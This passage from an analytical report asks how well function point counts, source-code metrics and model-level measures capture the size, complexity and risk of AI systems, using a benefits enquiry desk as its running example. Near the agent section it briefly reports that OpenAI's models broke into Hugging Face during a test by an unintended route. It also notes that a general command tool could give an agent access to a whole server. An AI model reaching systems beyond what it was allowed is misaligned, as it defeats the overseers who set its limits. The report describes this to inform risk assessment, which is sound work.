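| Write | The new salary record |
| Exit | A confirmation or error message |

This process has a size of 6 CFP. The system's size is the total for all its processes. For comparison, the software in a rice cooker has a size of 15 CFP in a collection of examples from COSMIC (2020).

Measurers count types of data movement, not how often each one happens. If a machine uses 100 identical sensors to check a sheet of paper for holes, their signals count as one Entry. A search through a file of a million records counts as one Read.

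### The older method

The International Function Point Users Group (IFPUG) maintains Albrecht's original method, which is probably still the most widely used for business software. Measurers count five types of function. Three are transactions (inputs, simple queries and more elaborate outputs), and two are data files, which the application either maintains itself or only consults. The measurer rates each function as low, medium or high in complexity and converts the rating into points. For example, a simple query gets 3, 4 or 6 points.

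Castro and Hernandes (2018), two Brazilian public auditors, collect the criticisms of this scheme in *A Metric of Software Size as a Tool for IT Governance*. A file can score 7 points with 19 fields and 10 with 20, although growing from 1 field to 19 doesn't change its score. Scores are also capped, so a very large function scores no more than a fairly large one. COSMIC counts avoid both problems because each extra data movement adds one point and a process can have any number of movements.

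### Counting the enquiry desk

Suppose the office wants to measure the size of the service its desk gives claimants. The scope is the whole desk, and the functional user is the claimant. All 500 questions go through the same steps, so there is only one functional process. The requirements also include a notice that appears when the office has withdrawn an answer to correct it.

| Movement | Data | CFP |
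|---|---|---|
| Entry | The chosen question | 1 |
| Read | The stored answer | 1 |
| Exit | The answer | 1 |
| Exit | A notice that no answer is available | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

The examples in the measurement manual from COSMIC (2020) include an enquiry of exactly this form, also at 4 CFP.

The LLM version has the same requirements, so its size is also 4 CFP. The count describes what the office asked for, which is to return an answer the caseworkers wrote when a claimant asks for it, however the developers store that answer. The size is therefore 4 even if the LLM has no stored answer to read because training has spread the caseworkers' text across 8 billion parameters. A table with 50,000 rows would also get 4. Under the IFPUG method, both versions get 8 points if the caseworkers maintain the answers in another application: 3 for a simple query and 5 for a small file that the desk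 only consults.

The number does change if the measurer draws the boundary elsewhere. Suppose the LLM runs on another company's servers and the measurer treats it as separate software. Instead of a Read, the desk then sends the question out, receives the answer, and may also receive an error message. In the manual's example, the same rearrangement raises an enquiry from 4 CFP to 6. Moving the table to a separate server would have the same effect, so an auditor could not infer from a 6 that the desk uses an LLM. A measurer could also treat the 500 answers as fixed text within the program, like the terms and conditions on a shopping site, and count no Read, which gives 3.

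Two careful people could therefore report counts of 3 and 6 for the same desk. This is why COSMIC tells measurers to record their choices. A regulator would have to prescribe those choices before it could compare counts from different suppliers.

Suppose the office adds a free-text box to the LLM version. The desk can then give advice that no caseworker has checked, but its functional size stays at 4 CFP because a question still comes in and an answer still goes out. The size could even fall to 3 if the measurer decides that an answer composed on the spot needs no Read.

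Measurers can also size a change by counting the movements whose data or processing must change. The free-text box would count as 2 or 3 CFP, so an auditor who asked for the size of every change would at least learn that something had changed. An unannounced switch from the table to the LLM would still count as zero.

### Attempts to size AI software

Lesterhuis and Abran (2019), in *COSMIC Sizing of Machine Learning Image Classifier Software Using Neural Networks*, measured the size of a system for recognising handwritten digits. A data analyst uses it to set up a neural network, prepare the images, train the network and study graphs of its progress. The system has seven functional processes, which total 39 COSMIC function points (CFP).

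The count doesn't include the neural network. The developers were reusing an existing one, so Lesterhuis and Abran treated it as a functional user, like the analyst, and counted only the data that passes between it and the surrounding software. Training the network comes to 5 CFP because the software receives the analyst's settings, sends them to the network, receives the results, sends them to the analyst, and can send an error message. Displaying a graph of the network's errors comes to 6 CFP because each axis is a separate Exit. If the analyst typed in larger numbers to build a network a thousand times larger, the count would still be 39 CFP. The client's requirement that the network classify at least 98% of digits correctly doesn't affect the count either.

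The count leaves out the network because Lesterhuis and Abran wanted to separate ordinary programming from specialist work on machine learning, so that a company could give the programming to people who are easier to hire. But someone who read only "digit classifier, 39 CFP" would misunderstand the figure, since none of the seven processes is the everyday use of the finished classifier.

Becha, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *BotCFP*, sized 51 functional processes from chatbots by hand and had certified experts validate the results. "Enter user prompt" came to 7 CFP, "Register with email" to 6 and "Delete conversation" to 4, so submitting a prompt to a chatbot is one data movement larger than signing up for an account. The paper distinguishes rule-based, "intelligent" and hybrid chatbots but does not use this classification in calculating the sizes.

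Becha and colleagues also built a tool that predicts the size of a process from its name alone, and trained it on 437 use cases from ordinary business software. On the chatbot processes, its best version was wrong by 1.14 CFP on average. The sizes vary so little that guessing 5 CFP every time would do about as well, with an average error of 1.11 CFP on the nine processes that the paper lists. If most chatbot functions are between 4 and 7 CFP, a chatbot's total size depends mainly on how many functions it has.

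In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Effectiveness of COSMIC Method for Sizing Chatbots' Requirements* (2026), Becha and three co-authors tested whether functional size reflects anything that users care about. They ranked chatbots by functional size and by a separate functionality score, and the two rankings were similar for 68.7% of the chatbots. But size did not correlate with users' ratings, downloads of the mobile chatbots or visits to the web ones. They conclude that COSMIC works for the application around the AI, but needs to be extended to what they call the AI layer.

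Companies can still use such counts to plan projects. In a thesis on software for underground mines, Vedadi Moghaddam sized a company's AI and embedded systems with COSMIC to build models for estimating later projects. One obstacle was that nobody had properly documented the software's requirements. A regulator could face the same difficulty, because a measurer without written requirements has to reconstruct them from screens and manuals.

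### Why the count leaves out the processing

The method is designed so that using an LLM does not affect the score. The introduction to ISO's *Software engineering — COSMIC* (2011), the international standard for the method, requires functional measures to be independent of technical decisions, so that organisations can compare the productivity of different technologies. If the LLM scored higher than the table, the office could not use the score to work out which version is the cheaper way to deliver the same service.

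The second omission, data manipulation, is more of a compromise. COSMIC's measurers don't separately count operations such as checking, sorting and calculating, because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure manipulation and combine the result with a count of data movements. They assume that each movement involves a typical amount of manipulation. According to COSMIC's introduction, this has proved reasonable for planning and estimating in the fields where people normally use the method. But a functional count would not have revealed Robodebt's central error, because dividing a year's income by 26 is data manipulation and adds nothing to the size.

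The assumption fails for software that does a lot of processing between movements. The standard's scope clause states that the method was not designed for software characterised by complex mathematical algorithms or "other specialized and complex rules". Its examples include expert systems and self-learning software, so the exclusion covers elaborate rules-based systems as well as LLMs. The desk's table is simple enough to be within scope. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and confirmed it without changes.

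COSMIC nevertheless publishes a case study called "Expert System Measurement", which its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists beside one on machine learning. This need not contradict the standard, because a measurer can count the facts that go into an expert system and the advice that comes out, as Lesterhuis and Abran did for the data around their neural network. The rules themselves would add nothing to the count, so an expert system with 50 rules and one with 5,000 get the same size if they take in the same groups of facts and give the same kinds of advice.

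An organisation that needs to measure the processing may add its own measure, but under the manual's rules it cannot report the result in CFP. No standard extension for AI exists yet. COSMIC has set up a taskforce to address what it calls "gaps and weaknesses" in its coverage of AI software, with a focus on sizing algorithms. The taskforce held a workshop in September 2024, and on 24 November 2026 COSMIC announced a case study on sizing the requirements of AI software.

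ISBSG's *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (2026), a short paper from a non-profit that collects data on software projects, reports that the taskforce's procedures are still at the initial design stage and that IFPUG has published no counting rules for AI. In the meantime, ISBSG advises companies to count what the AI does for its user, such as returning a prediction or classifying a document. This is sound advice for estimating costs, but the count does not measure the model.

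### Does SNAP fill the gap?

IFPUG has a second measure, the Software Non-functional Assessment Process (SNAP), for requirements that function points leave out. It covers 14 kinds of requirement, such as checking the data that users enter, running on several platforms and offering help screens. Measurers report the result in SNAP points, separately from function points.

One of the 14 kinds is logical and mathematical operations, so SNAP seems at first to measure what a functional count ignores. A measurer might well decide that the desk's LLM performs an extensive mathematical operation and the table doesn't, which would give the two versions different scores.

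The difference would be tiny, though. The points for such an operation depend on how many data fields and files it uses. The desk takes in one question and gives out one answer, so the LLM would add only a few points. A one-line formula would add just as many if it used the same fields. SNAP could help an office estimate the cost of unusual requirements, but the score doesn't grow with the number of parameters, the amount of training or the range of text a model might write.

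### Function points in IT governance

Castro and Hernandes argue that software size belongs in governance, and they propose a new metric for the purpose, Functional Elements. It replaces IFPUG's three ratings with a formula for each type of function. For a simple query, the formula is:

size = 0.75 + 0.76 × files + 0.10 × fields

The enquiry desk's query reads one file and has two fields, the question and the answer, so its size is 0.75 + 0.76 + 0.20 = 1.71. Each extra field increases the size slightly, with no sudden jumps and no upper limit.

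Castro and Hernandes tested the metric on 106 orders for programming work that a Brazilian government agency had placed with private companies. The orders covered four systems. Function points explained between 11% and 68% of the variation in effort within a system, and the new metric between 53% and 65%. The new metric did better for three of the four systems. This is useful evidence from real contracts, but the sample is small and the results concern only how many hours programmers worked.

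In Castro and Hernandes's paper, governance means the work senior managers do to direct an organisation's spending on information technology and check the results, which is narrower than its meaning in AI regulation. Brazilian federal bodies already use function points in contracts with software suppliers, and a more precise measure would help them pay a fair price. Castro and Hernandes also suggest using size to calculate other indicators, including the amount of software delivered per hour of work, the amount of rework and the number of failures per unit of size.

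The failure rate comes closest of these to measuring risk. If the desk has 8 failures a month and a size of 4 CFP, it has 2 failures per CFP, while a personnel system with 80 failures a month and 400 CFP has 0.2. The office's IT manager could reasonably conclude that the desk needs attention first. A risk assessor would rather know how many claimants received wrong advice and what they lost as a result. Dividing by functional size can mislead, because a small program may serve a million people.

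None of these sizing studies tests whether functional size is related to harm. Their evidence concerns effort, cost and, in the chatbot study, popularity.

### Counting what an agent can reach

A boundary count may be more useful for AI agents, because they act through other software. Under COSMIC's rules, every outside program that an agent exchanges data with is a functional user, and the measurer must identify each one. The count therefore produces a list of the outside programs the agent can reach. No study cited here has used such a list to assess risk, so this use is inferred from the counting rules.

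Suppose the benefits office turns its desk into an agent. A claimant types a request, and the LLM can consult the office's guidance, look up the claimant's file, book an appointment and order an emergency payment. If the measurer treats all this as one functional process and the LLM as part of the agent, the count is:

| Connection | Movements | CFP |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Request in, reply out, error notice out | 3 |
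| Stored guidance | Read | 1 |
| Case-file system | Enquiry out, file in | 2 |
| Appointment calendar | Booking out, confirmation in | 2 |
| Payment system | Payment order out, confirmation in | 2 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

The total rises from 4 CFP to 10, and this time the increase is relevant to a risk assessor. A rules-based program with the same connections would also get 10, which seems fair because it too could send a payment to the wrong person.

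An assessor can learn more from the list of connections than from the total. A second calendar would add as many points as the payment system did, although only the payment system can spend public money. An assessor could mark which connections let the agent change something outside itself and which only supply it with information. The original desk had none of the first kind. If the office repeated the count after each update, it would notice any new connection at once.

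One way the list could give false reassurance is that measurers count a very general tool like any other. If the office replaced the payment tool with one that runs any command on its server, the commands would be one Exit and the results one Entry, so the total would stay at 10. The agent might then reach every file and program on that server, including some the office had forgotten. An assessor would have to look up what each tool permits, because the count doesn't include that information.

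A function point count comes from the requirements, so it includes only the connections that somebody intended. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, they used a route that nobody had put in the specification. Even a careful functional count of the test system would not have listed Hugging Face among its users.

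## What do metrics of source code show about an AI system?

Metrics of source code are calculated from the text that programmers wrote. They therefore cover anything programmers added on their own, which a count based on requirements leaves out, and an auditor can use them without a complete specification. Engineers have used such metrics for about fifty years to find the parts of a program that are hardest to test and maintain. The best known are lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and the measures that the computer scientist Maurice Halstead proposed in the 1970s.

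### Three measures of one small routine

The table version of the enquiry desk could run on this routine in the programming language Python:

```
def reply(question, answers):
    if question in answers:
        return answers[question]
    return "No answer is available."
```

The routine receives the claimant's question and the table of answers. If the question is in the table, the routine returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns a notice.

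It has four lines of code, but even counting lines requires rules. Kochberger, Haindl and colleagues note in *ERCIM News* that tools differ in how they treat blank lines, comments and lines that import other code.

Cyclomatic complexity depends on decisions instead of length. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, argued that limiting the length of programs was not enough to keep them testable. A 50-line program made of 25 "if" statements in a row can have 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33.5 million, different routes through it. A program with a loop may have infinitely many. McCabe therefore counted only independent paths, a basic set from which one can build every other route. To find the number, an engineer draws the program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and the possible steps between them as edges. For one connected routine:

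cyclomatic complexity = edges − nodes + 2

The desk's routine has four nodes: the test, the two return statements and the exit. Four edges connect them, so the score is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The score always equals the number of decisions plus one, so the program with 25 decisions and 33.5 million routes scores 26.

Halstead's measures treat a program as a string of symbols. Operators are the fixed symbols and reserved words of the language, such as "if" and the brackets, and operands are the names and values that the programmer chose. The total number of symbols is the program's length, and the number of different symbols is its vocabulary. Then:

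volume = length × log<sub>2</sub>(vocabulary)

The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to pick one symbol from the vocabulary, so the volume approximates the number of bits needed to write the program. The desk's routine has 12 operators and 8 operands, which makes a length of 20. It uses 10 distinct operators and 4 distinct operands, so the vocabulary is 14 and the volume is 20 × 3.81, or about 76. A University of Miami example that calculates a factorial has only three lines but a volume of about 109, because each line contains more symbols.

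### Scoring the enquiry desk

A programmer could also write the desk's rules directly into the code, with two lines for each question:

```
if question == 17:
    return "You can claim while you are studying if ..."
```

With 500 such branches, the routine has 1,002 lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 501 and a Halstead volume of about 35,000. Each answer counts as one operand, regardless of its length or whether its advice is correct. Moving the same rules into a table reduces the routine to 4 lines, a complexity of 2 and a volume of 76. A full program would also have to load the table, which might add a few decisions.

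The LLM needs a longer program, but not a very long one. Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a C program of about 3,000 bytes that can run every size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. According to its SourceForge page, *llama2.c*, a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, runs models of up to about 7 billion parameters, nearly as many as the desk's LLM has.

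| Version of the desk | Lines of code | Cyclomatic complexity | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as 500 branches | 1,002 | 501 | None |
| Rules in a table | 4 | 2 | About 300 kilobytes |
| LLM | About 700 | Probably below 501 | About 16 gigabytes |

A larger model doesn't raise the program's complexity score. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers takes one loop over the rows and another inside it over the columns. The two loops count as two decisions, which gives a complexity of 3 whether the matrix has a hundred entries or a hundred million. The program reads the dimensions from the model's file, so a larger model makes the loops run longer without adding a path through the code.

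Code metrics don't measure most of what matters about the LLM because training changes the parameter file, not the program that runs the model. If the supplier retrained the model and it began giving wrong advice, all three measures would stay the same. Many rules-based systems have the same problem. An expert system often keeps its rules in a separate file from the program that applies them, so adding rules raises these scores no more than it raises a function point count.

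Engineers who build a learned component for a car mainly choose a learning method and prepare examples, so the component's quality depends on things like the training data, which code metrics don't cover (Heidrich, Kläs and colleagues, 2021, *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development*). An assessor could count the numbers in the model's file instead, but that measures the model rather than the code.

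The score is also a poor guide to how hard the rules are to check. McCabe's teams had to divide or rewrite any module that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". The desk's 500 branches score about fifty times that limit. But McCabe made an exception for long lists of independent cases, and the desk's rules are such a list. A caseworker can check each branch without thinking about the other 499. Robodebt's central rule, by contrast, needed only a division and a comparison, so it would score 2 because it contains one decision.

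### Is complexity just length?

McCabe had some evidence that his measure identified bad code. He received 24 subroutines from a large graphics system, many with scores between 16 and 64, and learned that the project's members had picked them because they were troublesome. The ranking by complexity closely matched the members' ranking by reliability. But longer subroutines usually contain more decisions and also give programmers more places to make mistakes, so the match alone can't show whether decisions or length caused the trouble.

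To separate the effects of complexity and size, researchers compare pieces of code of similar length or adjust for length statistically. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, did this for a large telecommunications program. They studied its classes, which are units of code that combine data with the routines that use it, and recorded which ones had caused failures in the field. The metrics that earlier studies had supported predicted faults at first, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size.

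Critics have questioned how general this result is. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounding variable must come before the thing it confounds, but engineers can measure many of these metrics as early as size. This is a serious objection to the claim that size causes the faults, but it matters less to an auditor, who only needs to know whether a complicated metric adds information beyond a line count.

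The evidence on that practical question is mixed. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) tested seven metrics on 23 systems with better statistical methods. Size consistently explained part of the link with defects for only one metric, the number of other classes a class depends on. For most of the others, the result varied by system. Tahir and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the effect of size on their own data.

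Line count is still hard to beat as a predictor of defects. Xu and colleagues, whose study of LLM software is discussed below, cite a survey of 72 defect prediction studies in which ranking modules by length matched or beat most of the sophisticated models. *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?* (2019) points out that although lines of code predict defects well, developers can't reduce defects by manipulating the number of lines, so this isn't a reason to regulate length.

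A program's history can provide information that its length doesn't. Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, analysed 14,795 files from ten open-source projects. After they divided each measure by file length, only one was still at least moderately correlated with maintenance work in as many as five projects. That measure counts cases where developers repeatedly change two files together although nothing in the code connects them. To calculate it, an auditor needs the record of past changes as well as the current code.

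### Prompts as part of the program

LLM applications add another difficulty because some of their logic is in the prompts. Suppose the office gives its LLM the instruction "If the claimant mentions eviction, show the emergency number first." This works much like a branch in a program, but a code metric counts the whole prompt as one piece of text.

Xu and colleagues built a tool called HECATE to measure both parts. It treats a prompt as a specification, an idea they adapted from Hoare logic, a method of proving that programs are correct. A prompt consists of rules, each with an action and sometimes a condition, and constraints that always apply. HECATE's model divides one real prompt for an AI software developer into three conditional rules and two constraints. The rules are to fix any syntax errors, to analyse failed tests, and to suggest improvements if the logic is right but the style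 is poor. The constraints are never to change the database's structure without approval and always to include explanations.

Xu and colleagues tested 52 metrics, 11 of them traditional. Some of the new ones apply an old idea to prompts. One is the share of a prompt's instructions that contain a word such as "if", "when" or "unless". In a component called RoleZero, 7 of 26 instructions do, so the score is 0.27. Other metrics count things older software didn't have, such as places where the code calls an LLM (12 in RoleZero) and prompt templates (15).

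To test the metrics, Xu and colleagues collected components, each of which connects a prompt to the tools the LLM can use. They removed trivial ones and took no more than 20 from any project, which left 118 components from 18 open-source repositories. The median component had 200 lines. They then measured three signs of maintenance effort in each component's history: how many parts developers had to fix more than once, in how many different months they changed it, and how many people worked on it. A metric passed only if it was significantly related to all three after adjusting for lines of code.

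Ten metrics passed, seven new and three traditional. The table compares some of them with cyclomatic complexity, which failed. Each figure is an average correlation with the three signs of effort, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Metric | Before adjusting for length | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct memory attributes | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Places that call the LLM | 0.38 | 0.38 |
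| Routines a component contains or calls directly | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions with a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Halstead volume | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Number of prompt templates | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Memory attributes are the variables a component uses to keep information between steps, such as a conversation history. Cyclomatic complexity failed as a predictor because it was strongly correlated with code length (0.87). The number of places in the code that call the LLM remained predictive because it depends more on how developers design a component than on how much code they write. Xu and colleagues conclude that a component is hard to maintain when it has many distinct elements to coordinate.

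Conditions in prompts seem to matter more for maintenance than conditions in code. The share of conditional instructions in prompts had a correlation of 0.27 with maintenance, compared with only 0.06 for the number of branches per line of code. The prompt metrics also remained significant after a further adjustment for the number of attributes in the code. But components whose prompts contained more constraints with words such as "must" and "never" tended to need slightly less maintenance.

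These effects are modest, since even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation that remains after adjusting for length. The study also did not adjust for popularity, which may explain part of the result because a widely used component probably attracts more contributors and more frequent changes.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 20 components from six repositories left out of the main study. Memory attributes again had a correlation of 0.40, and the number of attributes of any kind reached 0.44. Two prompt metrics fell to 0.19. The number of places that call the LLM was not among the four metrics that held up, because newer frameworks put those calls inside ready-made functions that HECATE doesn't recognise. The correlations for cyclomatic complexity and the Halstead measures turned negative. Xu and colleagues take the results as evidence that their best metrics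 generalise, but with only 20 components, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant by the main study's standard, and neither of the two highest does.

HECATE could help a software team decide which components to simplify. It is less useful to a risk assessor, because wrong advice to a claimant shows up in the version history only if somebody notices it and fixes the code. The LLM version of the enquiry desk could call its model from one place and keep no memory of earlier questions, so it would score 1 and 0 on the two strongest metrics. A component that called an LLM once and then paid out public money could get the same scores.

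### Code that LLMs find hard

*Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LM-CC, which has a similar name but is designed to predict how well an LLM will repair, translate or trace a piece of code. An LLM reads the code, and the method divides it wherever a block ends or the model is very uncertain about the next token. The score combines the amount of branching with the depth of nesting. Ten separate "if" statements get a lower LM-CC score than ten nested inside one another, although their cyclomatic complexity is the same.

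After adjusting for length, Xie and colleagues found correlations of −0.92 to −0.97 between LM-CC and the LLM's success on three kinds of task. These correlations look far stronger than HECATE's partly because they were calculated from averages for about ten groups of problems, which removes much of the random variation. In a second, more persuasive experiment, they rewrote programs to lower LM-CC without lowering cyclomatic complexity. The LLM's success rate rose from 13.4% to 16.2% for repairs and from 42.2% to 46.5% for translations.

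LM-CC could help an auditor who uses an LLM to review code, since it indicates where the LLM is likely to make mistakes. But it measures the code an LLM reads, so it can't show how complex or risky the LLM itself is.

### Different tools, different numbers

A legal rule based on a code metric would also need different tools to produce consistent values. Lefever and colleagues ran several popular tools on the same files. For one file, three tools gave 5,991, 6,301 and 13,533 lines of code. The file has only 7,631 lines, including blank ones, and the researchers could not explain the highest figure. The tools differed less on most files, and their line counts were closely correlated overall.

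The tools' complexity scores differed more. When Lefever and colleagues compared the 20 most complex files according to each tool, no two tools from different makers shared more than 13.5 of the 20 on average. After they divided the scores by length, the overlap fell to 2.9 at most. One cause was that the tools calculated different things. One tool gave a routine without branches a score of 0, while McCabe's definition gives it 1. Another counted the connections between a file's routines, which has little to do with the independent paths that McCabe's metric counts.

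Kochberger and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 tools. Line counts were mostly similar, while some results for other metrics were too different to compare. They recommend that anyone who reports a metric also name the tool used.

The same code can have different cyclomatic complexity scores, depending on the version of the metric. SciTools, which makes a code analysis tool, offers plain, strict and modified versions. The modified version counts a whole case statement (a list of alternatives, such as the desk's 500 questions) as one decision. If the programmer writes the desk's branches as a case statement with a fallback notice, the plain score is 501 and the modified score is 2.

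The tool also reports the sum, the maximum and the average for a program with several routines. Suppose the programmer divides the 500 branches among ten routines of 50, each with its own fallback, and adds an eleventh routine to choose between them. The ten routines score 51 each and the eleventh scores 10. The sum is 520, the maximum is 51 and the average is about 47. If a law applied to programs with "cyclomatic complexity above 100" without specifying which figure to use, this program would be covered under the sum but not under the maximum or the average.

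According to Heidrich and colleagues, carmakers' contracts already commonly require suppliers to deliver code that stays below fixed thresholds on a standard list of metrics. Heidrich and colleagues consider this too rigid, because no threshold suits every kind of software, and would have the parties choose measures to suit each project's goals. A carmaker and its supplier can at least agree on one tool and settle disputes between themselves. A legislature would find that harder, because its rule has to cover companies that use different languages and tools. It could name one version of one tool, but would then have to decide what happens when the maker updates the tool or stops selling it.

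A precise definition would make the number repeatable, but developers could still manipulate it. HECATE recognises memory attributes by words in their names, such as "history" or "cache", so a developer could lower the score by renaming a variable. Developers can also raise complexity on purpose. Kochberger and colleagues study obfuscation, in which a company protects its code from copying by making it harder to understand without changing what it does. If a law capped cyclomatic complexity, the benefits office could comply by moving its 500 rules from the code into a table, without changing any of the advice.

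## What do measures of the model itself add?

An auditor can close that loophole by measuring the rules or parameters themselves, wherever the developer stores them. The available measures describe a model's size, the computation needed to run it, its flexibility, and how far it can be compressed.

### Size and running cost

Anyone who has a model's file can count its parameters. The count also shows roughly what it takes to run the model. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a 200-token answer from the enquiry desk's LLM takes:

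2 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 200 = 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP

Reading a 20-token question adds another tenth. A program that checks the table row by row makes at most 500 comparisons, and one with an index makes only a few.

| | Table | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0 | 8 billion |
| Storage | About 300 kilobytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Work per answer | At most 500 comparisons | 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP |

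The LLM therefore takes more than six billion times as many steps to deliver the same text, but the gap depends little on the advice. A wrong answer of one token takes a two-hundredth as many steps as a correct answer of 200 tokens.

The compute needed to run a model does help to estimate the cost of an audit. Running all 500 questions through the LLM takes 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, or about 13 seconds on one A100 at 40% utilisation. Chips usually run less efficiently than that when they generate answers one at a time, but the computing cost is still trivial. Most of the audit's cost is the afternoon a caseworker spends reading the replies, and that takes the same time for both versions.

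### A proposed unit of AI work

Engineers have also looked for a unit of computational effort that would apply to any hardware. Sharma, Bidollahkhani and Kunkel (2025) propose one in *AI Work Quantization Model*, mainly for taxing AI and accounting for its energy use. They add up the speeds of a computer's processor, memory, graphics chip and storage, put the total on a logarithmic scale on which 1 represents roughly the fastest supercomputer, and divide the result by the running time in seconds. The full formula also has terms for data and network delays, but the worked examples leave them out.

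The validation is thin, covering one task (recognising handwritten digits) on three hardware set-ups. The runs took 600, 400 and 250 seconds and scored 0.000154, 0.000312 and 0.000579 respectively. Sharma and colleagues expected only minor differences between machines, but the fastest scored nearly four times as high as the slowest.

The formula causes this because it divides by time, so the same job scores higher when it finishes sooner. If the desk's table answers in a thousandth of a second and the LLM takes two seconds on the same server, the table scores 2,000 times higher, even though a measure of effort should give the LLM the higher score.

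The paper also equates one unit with 12 to 14 hours of human work, but dividing the 67 seconds a person took to do the digit task by the three scores gives 32 to 121 hours per unit. Sharma and colleagues don't test whether the score relates to harm or to the cost of checking a system. The unit is not ready for tax law, and it is even less ready for risk assessment.

### How many patterns could a model fit?

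A model's size and the resources needed to run it don't show how it uses its parameters. Rahmouni (2026), in *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, distinguishes architectural complexity, the visible size of a model's design, from statistical complexity, the flexibility the model actually uses when it learns from data. Statistical complexity can be low in a large model or too high for the available data in a small one.

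One of the best-known measures of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "pay if income is below X" has a VC dimension of 1. X can be set to pay or refuse any single claimant, but for two claimants with different incomes, no value of X would result in paying only the richer one. A family with a high VC dimension can match accidental patterns in its training data as easily as real ones.

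Suppose every question on the desk's menu had a yes-or-no answer. A table with 500 rows can hold any combination of answers, so its VC dimension is 500. Developers could very probably train the LLM to give any combination too, and the menu allows only 500 inputs, so the LLM's VC dimension is also 500. A free-text box would leave the table's figure at 500 and raise the LLM's enormously. Nobody knows how to calculate the LLM's new figure exactly, but it can't exceed 128 billion, the number of bits in the model's eight billion 16-bit parameters.

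Even an exact figure would be of limited use, because VC dimension describes a whole family of models. If the supplier retrained the LLM to give bad advice, the figure would not change.

VC dimension also fails to predict which models will do well on new cases. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a well-known experiment in which researchers trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels, although there was no pattern to learn. The same kind of network, with the same VC dimension, recognised new pictures well when trained on correct labels.

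### Why a model with many parameters can still generalise

According to Wilson, a model can be extremely flexible and still do well on new cases, as long as the training method favors simple solutions. Suppose an analyst fits a curve that may include powers of *x* up to 100, but adds a penalty that grows with each power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve will be a straight line. The fit uses higher powers only when the data require them, so adding more powers to the formula does little harm.

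Neural networks seem to have a similar preference even without such a penalty. One possible reason is that simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible parameter settings in a larger network, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson considers the full explanation an open question, but he is firm that parameter count is a poor measure of a model's complexity.

Statisticians often count effective parameters instead. In many methods, each prediction is a weighted average of the training data. To find the effective number of parameters, statisticians add up the weight that each data point has in its own prediction. A method that repeats every data point has as many effective parameters as there are points, while a method that always predicts the overall average has one.

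Rahmouni illustrates the difference with 75 simulated training points. Adding a penalty made a curve with 16 coefficients behave as if it had only about 5. But the penalised curve predicted new data worse than the original, with a typical error of 0.70 instead of 0.44, so a lower effective number of coefficients is not always an improvement. A decision tree with 75 end points predicted new data no better than one with 8. The example includes no neural network.

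Effective parameters may also resolve a puzzle called double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as its parameter count grows. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined cases involving decision trees and simple regression. In the tree experiment, researchers had enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more trees. The second fall began exactly where they switched methods. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against effective parameters, it followed the traditional U-shape. They did not study neural networks, so they offer no way to calculate effective parameters for the desk's LLM.

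### Information criteria

An information criterion combines a model's fit with a penalty for its complexity. The two most common are:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the probability the model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 data points, five extra parameters lower the AIC only if they raise ln *L* by more than 5, and the BIC only if they raise it by more than about 17.

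A benefits office could use these formulas to choose between two simple statistical models fitted to the same records, but not to compare the two versions of its desk. Nobody fitted the table to data, so it has no *k* in this sense. The LLM has one, but the theory behind the penalties assumes that every parameter setting gives a different model, and in a neural network many settings give the same model.

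A newer criterion, WAIC, avoids this assumption, but calculating it requires many plausible versions of the trained parameters, and ordinary training produces only one. Rahmouni therefore argues against a single complexity score for all AI models. He would report a model's fit, complexity and remaining uncertainty separately, using a complexity measure suited to the type of model. That is sensible for a statistician, but it leaves a regulator without a common scale. He discusses governance risks but doesn't test whether any of the criteria predicts them.

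### The local learning coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure designed for neural networks. It expresses how precisely the parameters must be set for the model to work as well as it does. The measure is based on the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds that of the trained model by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, this volume usually shrinks in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time ε is halved, it takes about λ more bits to specify a good enough setting.

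If a model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, has a loss of *u*² + *v*², both must be close to zero for the loss to be low, and λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², only their sum must be close to zero, because a change in *u* can cancel a change in *v*, and λ is 1/2. λ reaches its maximum, half the parameter count, when the data determine every parameter. For the desk's LLM, that maximum is 4 billion, and the true value is probably far lower.

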